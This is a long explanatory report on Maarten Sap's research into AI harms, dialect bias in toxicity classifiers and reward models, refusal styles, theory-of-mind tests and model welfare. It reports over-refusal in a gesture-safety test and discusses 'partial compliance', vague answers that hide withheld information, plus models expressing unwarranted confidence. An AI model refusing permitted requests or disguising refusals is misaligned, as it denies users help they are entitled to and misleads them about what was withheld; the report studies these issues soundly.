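# Maarten Sap's views on AI harms, AI safety and human-centered evaluation

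## Who Maarten Sap is and what he means by AI safety

Maarten Sap is a computer scientist who works on the social side of language technology, studying how well AI systems deal with people and which people they harm. He is an assistant professor of language technologies at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) in Pittsburgh, with a courtesy appointment in its Human-Computer Interaction Institute. He also works part-time as a research scientist and AI safety lead at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle. AI safety, in the broadest sense, is the effort to keep AI systems from doing harm. In the abstract for his April 10, 2026 talk, *Enabling Human-centric and Culturally Aware Safety of AI Agents* (University of Minnesota, 2026), Sap writes that AI safety "often overly focuses on technical solutions rather than human centered ones."

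The systems he has in mind are mostly large language models (LLMs), which learn from very large amounts of text to produce and interpret language. ChatGPT is the best-known product of this kind. Sap's abstract does not define "technical solution", but refusals are a good example. Engineers can train a model to turn down dangerous requests and then count every refusal as a success, but that count does not measure how a refusal affects the person who asked. One of the studies in the abstract found that the way a model refused strongly affected users' trust and their willingness to use it, and that many current models refused in the ways users liked least.

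Sap's other three examples are benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. HAICosystem and OpenAgentSafety test AI agents, which are language models that act over many steps, such as by using software tools. Both test agents in simulated situations that run over several turns, and Sap reports that they exposed previously unknown safety problems with tool use. MC-Signs covers gestures and other non-verbal signs that are offensive in particular cultures. Every type of system that Sap and his colleagues tested on it, including image generators, had a strong Western bias.

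Three of the four projects are themselves technical, and only the refusal study has users' reactions as its result. Sap must therefore be objecting to what technical safety research measures, not to technical work itself. His complaint is also about proportion, as the words "often" and "overly" show, but he gives no count of papers or budgets to support it. The abstract is strong evidence of what Sap thinks, but its account of the field as a whole is a well-placed insider's impression.

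### From social media to AI agents

Sap earned his bachelor's degree at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne in 2014 and began a doctorate at the University of Washington the next year, under Yejin Choi and Noah Smith. His thesis was titled *Positive AI with Social Commonsense Models*. He was an intern and then a postdoctoral researcher at Ai2, and joined CMU in 2022.

Sap's earliest work used language to study the people who wrote it. The first papers listed in his CV are about predicting social media users' age and gender from their vocabulary, and predicting each county's deaths from heart disease from the language of tweets. In Washington, he began working on conversational systems. He was on the student team that won Amazon's Alexa Prize in 2017 with a social chatbot called Sounding Board. He then helped build collections of everyday social knowledge, such as what a person probably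 wanted when they did something and how others would feel about it.

Sap has studied toxic language alongside social intelligence, which here means the ability to infer what others know, want and feel, and to act suitably on it. The term describes behavior and implies nothing about inner experience. His first papers on social knowledge date from 2018. In 2019 he and four colleagues published *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, on bias in the software that flags abusive posts, and a year later he co-wrote *RealToxicityPrompts*, a test of how readily language models produce toxic text. He has continued both lines of work since, though summaries of his career tend to put toxic language first.

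Agent safety is a later addition to Sap's research. Sotopia, an environment in which language models play out social situations with one another, appeared at a conference in 2024, and the agent benchmarks followed. On his homepage, Sap announced the conference presentation of HAICosystem in October 2025 and, a month later, an Amazon award for a project on measuring agent safety.

### The 2024 essay

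Sap's fullest statement under his name alone is *Artificial Social Intelligence?* (Sap, 2024), an essay in *The Bridge*, the magazine of the US National Academy of Engineering. In it, he divides his group's research into three directions. The first is to examine and improve the social intelligence of AI systems; his example is a study in which most models took sarcasm, metaphor and exaggeration far more literally than people do. The second is to find out whom language technologies work for and whom they fail, and it includes the research on hate speech, on toxicity and on bias against queer identities in training text. The third is to build systems for social good, such as tools that help people answer hateful posts or that analyze how stories create empathy. Safety is not one of the three directions, but it comes up in the projects he goes on to describe.

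In the essay, Sap argues that models have outgrown older tests, because a single question with a fixed answer no longer resembles the long exchanges people have with AI. He cites Sotopia, where he found models "significantly worse than humans at interactions." That finding applies to models of the same generation as GPT-4, which he names, and AI has progressed rapidly in the two years since. His argument about test formats has aged better, since it becomes stronger as models improve.

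A second project concerns confidence, and understanding it requires knowing how developers train these models. They first teach a model to continue text. People then compare its answers and choose the ones they prefer. The developers use those choices to train another system, a reward model, which scores any new answer by how much people would probably like it. They then adjust the language model over many rounds so that its answers earn higher scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and developers use it to make models helpful and safe.

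Sap and his colleagues compared how often models used phrases of certainty, such as "I'm sure the answer is", and phrases of doubt. Models expressed certainty far more often, and in nearly 50% of cases they did so with an incorrect answer. The researchers traced this pattern to training on human preferences. A plausible explanation is that people like answers that sound confident, so the reward model learns to score confidence as well as accuracy. Reward models also learn other preferences from their training data. In a later study Sap co-wrote, they gave lower scores to text in African American English than to standard English with the same meaning.

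The group then measured how the confident phrasing affects users. In a trivia game, participants could rely on a language model's answer to each hard question or decline it, and they won points only for relying on a correct answer. Expressions of certainty led people to rely on the model's answers even when the answers were wrong. Sap calls users' perception of AI output and their reliance on it "a missing focus in AI safety," which is an earlier and more specific version of the Minnesota claim. The game had low stakes, so it leaves open how far a patient or a lawyer would rely on the same phrasing. But the result does show that the danger of an error depends partly on its wording, which a test of accuracy alone would miss.

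The essay's third project, ParticipAI, surveys the public about future uses of AI. In a study led by Sap's student Jimin Mun, 295 people of varied backgrounds imagined what they might use AI for in ten years. They listed the harms and benefits of allowing each use and of forbidding it, and judged whether it was acceptable. Their worries were often not closely related to what companies were building. They included public distrust of AI and too much faith in technology as a solution. Participants' judgments also depended heavily on what they thought would happen if an application was *not* developed. Sap concludes that lay people should have a part in decisions that industry and policy makers now mostly make between themselves. This conclusion goes beyond the data, since a survey can record what people fear but can't settle how much say they should have. But it shows what "human-centered" means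 to him in its broadest sense.

### His own words and shared work

An essay with one author is the best evidence of that author's views. Sap's talk abstracts are also in his own voice, though they are short and partly meant as advertisements. The most revealing is his keynote abstract for *SocialLLM* (2026), a workshop at ICWSM, a conference on the web and social media. The workshop took place less than seven weeks after the Minnesota talk. In the abstract, Sap asks when researchers should trust simulations of social life, and answers that simulated users behave differently from real people and make agents look better than they are. This warning applies to his own benchmarks HAICosystem and OpenAgentSafety, which use simulation. He still considers simulation worthwhile for some purposes, including safety tests of agents.

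This report treats direct quotations in interviews as statements of Sap's own views. In *Responsible Language Model Design and Personalization for Minority Users*, an article from the Block Center, a CMU center on technology and society, he recalls asking a class how they would feel about an AI that adapted to their dialect. An Indian student welcomed the idea, but an African American student was uncomfortable with it. "There's a clear tension between personalization and profiling or stereotyping," he said, and he tied it to each person's relationship with dominant social groups. The article also summarizes his papers, but the center wrote those summaries.

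Most of Sap's publications are joint work, often led by his students. *When Should AI Read the Room?* (Mathur, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on what the public thinks of social intelligence in AI agents, has nine authors. Sap is listed last, a position that usually goes to a senior researcher in this field. Every author of such a paper was willing to sign its conclusions, but readers can't tell from it which conclusions Sap would argue for most strongly or what policy he would draw from them.

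Group statements are less direct evidence of Sap's own views. In June 2026 he and three other researchers ran a week-long seminar in Germany. The aims all four signed in Schloss Dagstuhl's *Social Intelligence in AI Systems* (2026) include "robust, human-centered frameworks" for evaluation. According to the Lamarr Institute's *Dagstuhl Seminar Brings Together International Experts*, participants wanted tests that follow people over time and measure trust, learning, autonomy and wellbeing. That is consistent with Sap's writing, but it is the conclusion of about thirty people. Paraphrase is weaker evidence still. The organizers of a January 2026 workshop in Singapore report in ToM4AI's *Workshop Summary* (2026) that Sap stressed gaps in models' understanding of individuals, relationships and cultures, but the wording is theirs.

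Sap's homepage describes his research themes in the first person ("My research group explores..."), but under a notice that the OpenAI API generated the descriptions and that they may contain inconsistencies. They aren't evidence of his opinions, though they are a fair guide to the titles of his papers.

### How "safety" entered the description

Sap has not always described this work as safety. An older biography, Underline's *Maarten Sap*, describes his work as making language systems socially intelligent and studying "social inequality and bias in language." By 2026, his standard biography listed "safety risks" alongside inequality and biases. His 2024 CV lists him as a visiting research scientist at Ai2 and does not mention leading on safety.

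The course he teaches at CMU changed in the same way. In spring 2022, before he took it over, it was called Computational Ethics for NLP, or natural language processing (*11-830*, 2022). By 2024 it was called *11-830 Ethics, Social Biases, and Positive Impact in Language Technologies* (Carnegie Mellon University, 2024), and its philosophical topics had been expanded to include AI alignment, the problem of fitting an AI system's behavior to human intentions or values. The schedule had weeks on bias, abusive language, misinformation, privacy and social good, but none on loss of control over AI. The title later became Ethics, Safety, and Social Impact in NLP and LLMs.

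A new title is weak evidence that Sap changed his mind. He was already studying most of what he now calls safety as bias, toxicity or ethics, and the main addition is the agent benchmarks. Labels in this area also change with fashion and funding, both toward and away from "safety". Schmidt Sciences, which funds OpenAgentSafety, lists the project under its Science of Trustworthy AI program on its page *Maarten Sap*. An earlier version of the page gave the program's name as AI Safety Science.

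### Two uses of "AI safety"

Some people use "AI safety" to mean protecting people from harm that present systems do, such as a chatbot's false medical advice. Others use it to mean keeping control of future systems that could rival or surpass human abilities. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) reserves the term for the second meaning and calls research on bias, misinformation, privacy and the like "AI ethics". By his definitions, nearly all of Sap's work would be AI ethics, including much of what Sap does as a safety lead.

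Researchers who use the term in Häggström's way describe its core quite differently from Sap. In *Research Projects*, the Center for AI Safety says it aims to reduce "high-consequence, societal-scale risks" and refers to a technical challenge "at the heart of AI safety." CoRe Safe AI, a research center at Sap's own university, CMU, holds a similar view. It welcomes experiments on current models but warns that focusing only on them could draw attention away from future problems. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has the opposite worry. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she criticizes Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for focusing more on possible catastrophes than on chatbots' ordinary errors ever since its first safety policy.

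Häggström, who sides with the researchers on loss of control, attributes the quarrel to a fear that one cause takes attention and money from the other. He found that demands for the other camp to step back came overwhelmingly from the ethics side. He also cites two preliminary studies from 2023 that suggest attention to one cause doesn't have to reduce attention to the other. In one, work on present harms gained support during a surge of publicity about extinction. In the other, people who had read about extreme risks became more willing to address everyday ones. He considers neither study conclusive.

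Sap's sentence about technical solutions, as worded, contrasts technical remedies with human-centered ones, which is a different distinction from Khlaaf's between present harm and future catastrophe. Either kind of remedy could address present or future harms. A filter for toxic text is a technical answer to a present harm, while a law requiring human approval before an AI system takes an irreversible step would be an institutional answer to a future one. ParticipAI also looked ten years ahead, though at uses that ordinary people might want. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for the US broadcaster NPR, likewise describes a range of competing voices rather than two opposing sides.

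Häggström would also drop the labels "near-term" and "long-term," since many experts now expect the critical systems within years. "Long-term risk" is still used to mean very large or irreversible harm, including loss of human control, regardless of when it might happen. Sap does not discuss such risk in the 2024 essay or the two 2026 abstracts. He comes closest in the ICWSM abstract, where he mentions "increasingly autonomous AI agents" while discussing how to test them.

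## Harm, social context and the people affected

Much of Sap's research on harm follows an argument that readers have to piece together from several papers. Whether words cause harm depends on who says them, who hears them and where. A system that judges the words alone will therefore make mistakes, and some groups will suffer them more often than others. So developers should measure safety for particular groups, and people from those groups should have a say in what counts as harm. Such harm is sociotechnical, meaning it arises from a system together with the people, institutions and inequalities around it.

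The claims about words and mistakes are empirical, and Sap and his colleagues have tested them most thoroughly on dialect. Evidence can support the conclusion but not prove it, because the conclusion is partly a value judgment.

### Dialect and false alarms

African American English (AAE) is a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation, common among Black Americans but not unique to them. Some of its everyday phrases contain words that outsiders read as abuse. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from Perspective, a public tool that scores text for toxicity. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" scored 95%, though speakers of the dialect understand both as harmless.

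Developers train such tools on posts labeled by paid annotators. The team examined two widely used collections of labeled tweets, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000, and estimated each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary. In both, tweets that looked like AAE were more likely to have a label such as "offensive" or "abusive". The team then trained a classifier on each collection and measured how often it gave these labels to tweets that the annotators had not labeled that way. Among those tweets, the classifier trained on the smaller collection labeled 46.3% of the AAE tweets "offensive", compared with 9.0% of the tweets in white-aligned English. For "abusive" in the larger collection, the rates were 26.0% and 4.5%.

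Suppose a platform has 10,000 inoffensive posts, 1,000 in AAE and 9,000 in white-aligned English, and a filter makes errors at the first pair of rates. It wrongly flags 463 posts in AAE and 810 in white-aligned English, a total of 1,273, or 12.7% of all the posts. Writers of AAE produced 10% of the inoffensive posts but 36% of the wrongly flagged ones, a disparity that the overall rate doesn't show.

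Overall accuracy can be even more misleading. On the smaller collection, the classifier was more accurate for AAE tweets (94.3%) than for white-aligned ones (87.5%). The AAE figure is consistent with so many false alarms only if annotators had marked at least 87% of the AAE test tweets offensive. A classifier can then score well by flagging nearly everything. The collection's compilers searched for tweets containing terms from a hate speech database, so its error rates may not carry over to ordinary posts.

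The team therefore also ran the classifiers on other tweets. In a set of 56 million, the classifiers labeled AAE tweets offensive or abusive more than twice as often as white-aligned ones. In another set, whose users had reported their own race, tweets by Black users were 1.5 times as likely to be labeled offensive. These tweets had no human labels to check against, so the differences show bias only if the average tweet is equally toxic in each dialect, an assumption Sap and colleagues state in a footnote. Comparing false-alarm rates doesn't require that assumption, but it does rely on the annotators' labels. When an annotator wrongly marked a harmless AAE tweet offensive and the classifier agreed, the test counted the classifier as correct, so the true gap may be wider.

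An experiment with annotators tested more directly whether context changes how people judge words. Workers rated 1,351 tweets, and some workers saw a note about the tweet's dialect or its author's likely race. Without a note, workers said that an AAE tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of ratings. The figure fell to 33.1% with the note on dialect and 30.1% with the note on race. The notes changed the ratings, but it is less certain that they made them more accurate, since three quarters of the workers were white and some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

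Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found the same pattern in five collections of tweets. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier to detect toxic posts while ignoring signs of dialect. This substantially reduced false alarms on AAE and barely affected detection. The researchers could look for this technical remedy only after someone had counted errors by dialect. All these classifiers predate today's language models, so their error rates are out of date.

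### The same question for reward models

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, looked for a similar bias in 17 reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They started with 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and used rule-based software to rewrite the prompts and answers in AAE, which they call African American Language. A reward model is accurate if it scores the better answer higher. All 17 were less accurate on the rewritten text, by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

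Some of the errors concerned safety. For the question "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one model correctly scored a refusal above an answer that supplied a PIN. For the AAE version, "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it scored the answer with the PIN higher. Another model favored a sympathetic answer to someone asking where to euthanize a sick dog, but favored a flat refusal when the exchange was in AAE. Speakers of the dialect could therefore get less protection or less help. The four-point gap is small compared with those of 2019, although the measures differ. But developers use reward models to shape how other models answer everyone, so even a small bias could spread widely.

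The reward models also gave the rewritten text lower scores in general, and they scored replies in mainstream English higher even when the prompt was in AAE. This evidence is weaker because the rewriting software may have produced odd sentences. In an earlier check of part of that software, AAE-speaking students rated its output 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. Mire and colleagues also scored 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated. Six models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the AAE version higher, and two showed no significant difference. This test was also limited because the texts were mostly tweets and had no prompts, unlike the material that reward models normally score. The loss of accuracy is therefore better established than a general tendency to score AAE lower.

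The paper ends by recommending that developers let speakers of AAE and other non-dominant dialects decide how language technology treats their dialects.

### Should a model speak the user's dialect?

Speakers may disagree on the answer, as the two students in Sap's class did. According to the Block Center, the uneasy student disliked the thought of an AI learning about her or imitating her.

*Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025) studied how 498 speakers of African American English and 487 speakers of queer slang in the United States responded to an AI agent that used their dialect or slang. Participants watched two short videos and answered hard questions about details, such as the color of a woman's watch. The agent offered suggestions in standard English for one video and in the participant's own dialect or slang for the other. Participants could accept each suggestion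 or work out the answer themselves. The researchers expected people to trust and rely on an agent that talked like them.

AAE speakers instead relied slightly more on the agent that used standard English, trusted it more and found it less frustrating. These effects were small, at 0.12 standard deviations for reliance and about 0.2 for trust and frustration. Their preference was clearer when they had to choose between the agents (0.44). Speakers of queer slang showed no significant difference in trust or reliance and no overall preference. The agent that used slang gave them a stronger sense that someone was there, but it also frustrated them more. The paper's abstract says that both groups relied more on the agent that used standard English, which overstates the result for speakers of queer slang.

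Comments varied widely within each group. One AAE speaker wrote that the dialect agent's answers "felt more like me talking", while another thought they sounded like a joke. One speaker of queer slang enjoyed being called "diva", and another felt mocked.

Basoah and colleagues offer two explanations for the AAE speakers' reaction. The first is that the imitation was poor, which better imitation could fix. GPT-4 wrote the dialect phrases, and some participants found them artificial even though other people had checked them beforehand. The second is that a machine has no claim to an identity that comes from belonging to a community, in which case a more fluent imitation might offend just as much. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because every participant saw the same kind of generated phrases, one suggestion at a time.

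On average, the AAE speakers in this experiment preferred an agent that used standard English, which also complicates the claim in *Rejected Dialects* that reward models show bias when they favor mainstream English in reply to AAE. The two papers are compatible if understanding a dialect is treated separately from speaking it. A model that protects a user's privacy less well because of her grammar fails her whatever style she prefers. Whether it should reply in her dialect depends on what she wants, and the safest way to find out is to ask. Basoah and colleagues recommend agents that adjust their style to the context, but an agent that does so unprompted has to guess who it is talking to, which is close to what made Sap's student uneasy.

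### When people in a group disagree

If members of a group disagree this much, measuring safety for the group may only replace one misleading average with another. This objection is stronger against the idea that a group's judgment should define harm than against the findings on errors. A filter that hides a harmless post has made a mistake, and researchers can count such mistakes by dialect even if the dialect's speakers disagree about much else.

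For *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), which Sap co-wrote, 100 people rated how harmful 150 requests to an AI system were, on a scale from 0 to 100. Many of the requests were deliberately borderline. The raters' traits, including age, gender, education, politics and moral values, explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings. Combinations of traits raised this to about 7%, while features of the requests explained 27%. Race, income, religion and sexual orientation did not predict ratings on their own, but experience of online toxicity did. The low figures partly reflect the design, since the requests ranged from harmless to plainly dangerous. Even so, knowing someone's group does little to predict how harmful that person will find a request.

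Li and colleagues respond by modeling individuals. When they adapted safety models to each person, the models predicted people's ratings significantly better, though there was still much room for improvement. This deals with the problem of averages, but it requires detailed information about each user, which again raises the worry about profiling. It also doesn't settle whose view should win when one answer affects several people who disagree.

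Yerukola, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gesture*, chose a different solution for MC-Signs, their test of offensive gestures. The test has 288 pairings of a gesture with a country, such as crossed fingers in Vietnam, where the sign can be obscene. About five people from the same part of the world rated each pairing. The researchers counted a gesture as offensive if three raters found it at least rude, or if a single rater called it hateful. They reason that AI systems should avoid content that some people experience as hateful, even if others in the same country don't mind it. The rule protects minorities, but it can let one rater, who may be from a neighboring country, decide for a whole country.

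The test also measures excessive caution, which has its own drawbacks. Given pictures of the gestures, GPT-4o caught 87% of the offensive ones but correctly cleared only 42% of the others. The image generator DALL-E 3 erred the other way, refusing only 10.7% of requests for offensive gestures. Both systems are now old, but developers still have to choose between these two kinds of error.

A more modest reason to consult the public is that lay people and experts each notice harms that the other group misses. Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) conclude this in *Particip-AI*, the survey of 295 people that Sap described in his essay. When asked what misuse or unintended effects could do, participants most often named social and psychological harms such as manipulation and misinformation (35%), followed by economic harms (33%). About 6% mentioned extinction. Participants rarely raised environmental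 costs or the treatment of workers who label data, which experts do discuss. Still, 83% thought that the application they had chosen to consider should go ahead. All participants lived in the United States and used an online survey platform, so the study left out many people whom a wider consultation would need to reach.

### What users like and what is safe

Another difficulty with consulting users is that they may like unsafe answers. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) show this in *Let Them Down Easy!*, a study of refusals that Sap presents as human-centered safety work. They had 480 participants judge eight exchanges each, or 3,840 in all. Each exchange paired a neutral question with a good or bad motive for asking it. For example, a request for classic jokes came either from a humorist compiling a book or from someone who wanted to use the jokes against a group of people. Participants played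 the person asking, read an answer that GPT-4o had written in advance, and rated how helpful, transparent and frustrating it was, among other qualities.

The model refused flatly, refused with a reason, declined and suggested a safer topic, answered in full, or gave general information without usable details. The researchers call this last style partial compliance and count it as a kind of refusal. Participants liked full answers best and flat refusals least. Compared with a full answer, a flat refusal lowered positive ratings more than twice as much as partial compliance did. Participants' assigned motives made almost no difference overall.

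The nine language models in the study rarely used partial compliance, and reward models often scored it lowest of all the refusal styles. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently. All participants were in the United States, each exchange lasted one turn, and the researchers could not check whether people stayed in their roles. They also did not balance the sample by demographic group, so the study covers users in general and not the uneven harms examined in Sap's other work.

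Participants preferred full answers even when they were playing someone with bad intentions. Zheng and colleagues rightly call this concerning, because a model trained only to please such users would learn to help with malicious requests. They propose letting preferences guide how a model refuses while safety standards limit what it reveals. They also argue that developers should put more effort into wording refusals and less into detecting intent. But their own results show that detecting intent "still adds substantial value", since it helps a model refuse the right people.

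Their solution works only if a partial answer withholds enough, but the study did not measure how much such an answer would help someone with a real plan to do harm. The researchers used neutrally worded questions and screened every answer for harmful content, so no participant could have obtained anything dangerous. A single exchange also cannot show whether a patient user could combine several general answers into a useful one. This hardly matters for a request about jokes, but a flat refusal may be the better choice for a request about weapons, even if it annoys people.

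Partial compliance also raises a problem of honesty that the paper doesn't address. By definition, such an answer looks cooperative but is deliberately vague, and it doesn't disclose that anything has been withheld. Participants rated these answers as more transparent than flat refusals, perhaps because they didn't recognize them as refusals. Someone with a legitimate question could mistake the vague answer for the best one available and stop looking. Sap has warned that confident wording leads people to rely on wrong answers, and a disguised refusal could mislead them in much the same way. When a model openly declines and suggests a related topic, people at least know they need to look elsewhere, even though participants liked that style less.

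## Claims that language models have minds or feelings

People debating whether AI has a mind often mix up three claims: that a language model passes tests of social reasoning, that it does so by representing what other people think, and that it has feelings or interests of its own. Each could be true without the next. For example, a model might pass a test by matching it to similar stories in its training text. Having feelings also doesn't require passing, since a two-year-old who would fail the same test still has them.

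Sap and his colleagues found in 2022 and 2023 that language models failed many tests of social reasoning. He told reporters at the time that models were exploiting patterns in text, and that even very high scores would not show that they really understood other minds. He has said much less about whether models have feelings, and in his few remarks he mostly dismisses the question.

### Testing for false beliefs

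The best-known tests concern theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others, including beliefs one knows to be false. In the Sally-Anne test, Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The person being tested must say where Sally will look for the marble. The right answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know that the marble has moved. Children develop this ability between about four and six years old, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the research. A harder question is where Anne thinks Sally will look, because it involves a belief about a belief.

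In February 2023, Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, announced that theory of mind had emerged spontaneously in recent language models. He had given the models 40 stories in which a character forms a false belief. Whang (2023) reported in the *New York Times* article *Can a Machine Know That We Know What It Knows?* that GPT-3.5 predicted the character's belief or behavior correctly 90% of the time and GPT-4 95%.

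All of Kosinski's original stories featured a false belief, so a model could do well by always picking the answer that didn't match reality. The version he published in 2024 fixed this. Each of its 40 tasks had eight scenarios: a false-belief story, three closely matched stories in which the character's belief was true, and a reversed version of all four. A model had to get all eight right to solve the task. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, and the GPT-3.5 model from November 2022 solved 20%. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025), a review of the dispute, describes GPT-4's performance as comparable to that of six-year-old children.

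The stricter scoring explains much of the drop. If a model's errors were independent, it could get 82% of the individual scenarios right and still solve only 20% of the tasks, because 0.82 to the eighth power is about 0.2. By the same reasoning, GPT-4 would have been right on about 96% of scenarios. Kosinski also interpreted the results more cautiously in the published paper, where he presents an ability like theory of mind as an intriguing possibility.

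### Sap's two studies

Sap had reached the opposite conclusion before Kosinski's announcement, using an older model. In *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (2022), Sap, Le Bras and colleagues gave GPT-3 two tests. The first used 1,954 three-choice questions from SocialIQa, a collection of about 38,000 questions on people's motives and reactions in everyday situations. GPT-3 got 55% right, more than 30 percentage points below people. It often confused the characters. For example, after Aubrey babysat Tracey's children, it predicted that Tracey would want to save up for a vacation, which fits Aubrey, who earned the money.

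The other test, ToMi, consists of computer-generated stories similar to Sally-Anne. Given a few worked examples, GPT-3 correctly answered 90–100% of questions about where an object was or had been, but at best 60% of questions about where a character thought it was. Guessing between the two possible answers would score 50%. The researchers suspected that the training text was part of the cause. Books and news articles tend to follow one main character and leave out what every reader already knows, and they don't show the writer rephrasing for a confused listener. The researchers concluded that making models larger was probably not the most effective remedy.

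In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023), Shapira, Levy and colleagues, including Sap, ran 15 language models on six tests. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle hints from its owner, and the researchers wanted to know whether the models were also relying on hints. Scores varied widely. One model got 96% on a test about the behavior of animated shapes, while GPT-4 got 27% on a test about tactless remarks, less than it would have scored by always giving the most common answer.

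The team also altered Kosinski's stories, using an idea from the Harvard psychologist Tomer Ullman. In one of Ullman's examples, a transparent bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Models predicted that the story's character would expect chocolate, even though the popcorn was visible. GPT-4 answered 97.5% of the belief questions correctly in Kosinski's original stories about someone moving an object. It got none right when the container was transparent, or when the object went on top of the container instead of inside. An earlier model from 2022 had scored 66.7% and 71.4% on these two versions, respectively.

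That is strong evidence against a general ability in GPT-4, though each percentage is based on few stories because the team had only 73 examples of this type across all versions. The failures also have more than one possible explanation. Shapira and colleagues suggest that developers had trained newer models to be cooperative, so the models may have treated every detail as important, including a label that no longer mattered. A model that overlooks the word "transparent" may have misread the story rather than failed to reason about beliefs. People can miss such details too, so human scores on the same altered stories would help distinguish misreading from a failure to reason about beliefs.

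### Why the press gave two scores

Whang reported that the most advanced models passed about 70% of Sap's tests, which numbered more than 1,000. The following month, the magazine *Discover* reported that GPT-4 scored 60% on more than 1,300 questions about characters' mental states. Both numbers probably come from ToMi. In an appendix dated March 30, 2023, Sap and colleagues put GPT-4 at 59% and GPT-3.5 at 60% on mental-state questions alone. Shapira and colleagues put both models at 70% on a sample of all ToMi questions, including the easy ones about where an object is.

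The arithmetic supports this reading. About 28% of the questions in the full set were factual, so a model that got 98% of those right and 59% of the others would score 70% overall.

If this is correct, the *Times* was wrong to describe 70% as the models' success rate at attributing false beliefs. GPT-3.5 got only 46% of the false-belief questions right, slightly worse than guessing. *Discover* also made the test of GPT-4 sound larger than it was. GPT-3 answered the full set of 1,342 mental-state questions, while the newer models answered a random sample of 400 ToMi questions of all kinds.

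### What would count as evidence

Sap told Whang that even a score of 95% on theory-of-mind tests would not be evidence of real theory of mind. He said models usually fail in a patterned way because they make "spurious correlations," picking up on features of a story that happen to go with the right answer. His 2022 paper uses the same logic: a model with theory of mind should be able to solve these tests, but solving them doesn't prove that the model has it.

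Sap is right that a single score can't distinguish reasoning from a shortcut. But if no score would count as evidence, the claim can be tested only if something else would. Shapira and colleagues propose that researchers pair easy and hard questions and require a model to answer both, report the lowest score among different types of question, and check that success doesn't depend on how they ask. Researchers also need to see the training data, because it may include the test questions. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training data included some material from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests that contains the SocialIQa questions Sap's team had used.

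One of their criteria is too strict. They write that a model that fails even one theory-of-mind task does not have theory of mind in general. By that standard, many people wouldn't have it either, since adults also struggle as questions about beliefs become more layered. A fairer test would be whether models fail on the same stories as people and for similar reasons.

Behavior alone may never establish how a model gets its answers, so researchers also need to examine its internal activity, as Sap and colleagues recommended in 2022. The most convincing evidence would come from finding a pattern of activity that encodes what a character believes, changing it, and seeing the model's predictions about that character change to match, across many kinds of story. Finding the pattern alone would be weaker evidence, because the model might not use it.

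Sap said in *Discover* that language models "don't have representations of the world, they don't have embodiment," which went further than his own research. His tests measured models' answers, so they could not show that models lacked internal representations. His 2022 paper cites evidence that models trained only on text form some representations of the situations they read about. Sap was more careful in his paper with Shapira, which leaves the question of whether a machine could develop humanlike cognition to philosophers.

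### Social reasoning in 2026

The scores from 2022 and 2023 are out of date. In *NICE*, Qi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested five leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 137 social situations set in China. The task was to rank three possible responses from best to worst, and an answer counted only if the whole ranking matched the experts'. The models averaged 75.1%, compared with 70.4% for 14 educated Chinese adults. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 78.8%. Models were weakest on communication, including non-verbal communication and conversations over several turns.

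Models can now outscore people on a written test of social judgment, which would have been hard to predict from GPT-3's results. This doesn't settle whether Sap was right to doubt that scale would be enough, because developers have changed their training methods as well as model size. The human group was also small, and choosing among finished responses is easier than writing a good one.

In *Social Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied that harder task. Fifteen models, the newest from early 2026, each played a character in a written scene, such as a tense reunion between two former colleagues. Each model first set out what the characters were thinking, then wrote what its own character would say or do. Trained annotators compared the results in pairs, casting 17,676 votes. The annotators' comments were mostly negative, and they criticized the characters' behavior more than the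 models' understanding of the scene. Models often recognized a conflict but failed to calm it or resolve the problem behind it.

The rankings compare the models only with each other, so they can't show how far the models were from people. Each model also wrote only one turn per scene, so annotators had to guess how a relationship would develop. Still, the gap between understanding and acting supports Sap's long-standing preference for tests such as Sotopia, in which models have to interact. Neither study from 2026 shows how models arrive at their answers.

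### Model welfare

Model welfare is the idea that an AI system might have interests or experiences that people should take into account. In 2025, in remarks to Victor Dey for *Forbes* and on Bluesky, Sap called it a "silly framing" and a distraction from the tension between safety and usefulness. This tension recurs in his research, since a model that refuses more requests may be safer but helps fewer people.

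In August 2025, Anthropic introduced the best-known welfare measure, letting two of its Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users. In *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025), the company said it was "highly uncertain" whether Claude had any moral status, but wanted low-cost ways to reduce the risk in case it did. In tests before release, Claude had shown a strong preference against harmful tasks, apparent distress when users kept asking for harmful content, and a tendency to end such conversations when it could. Anthropic said the feature was also relevant to alignment and to its safeguards against misuse.

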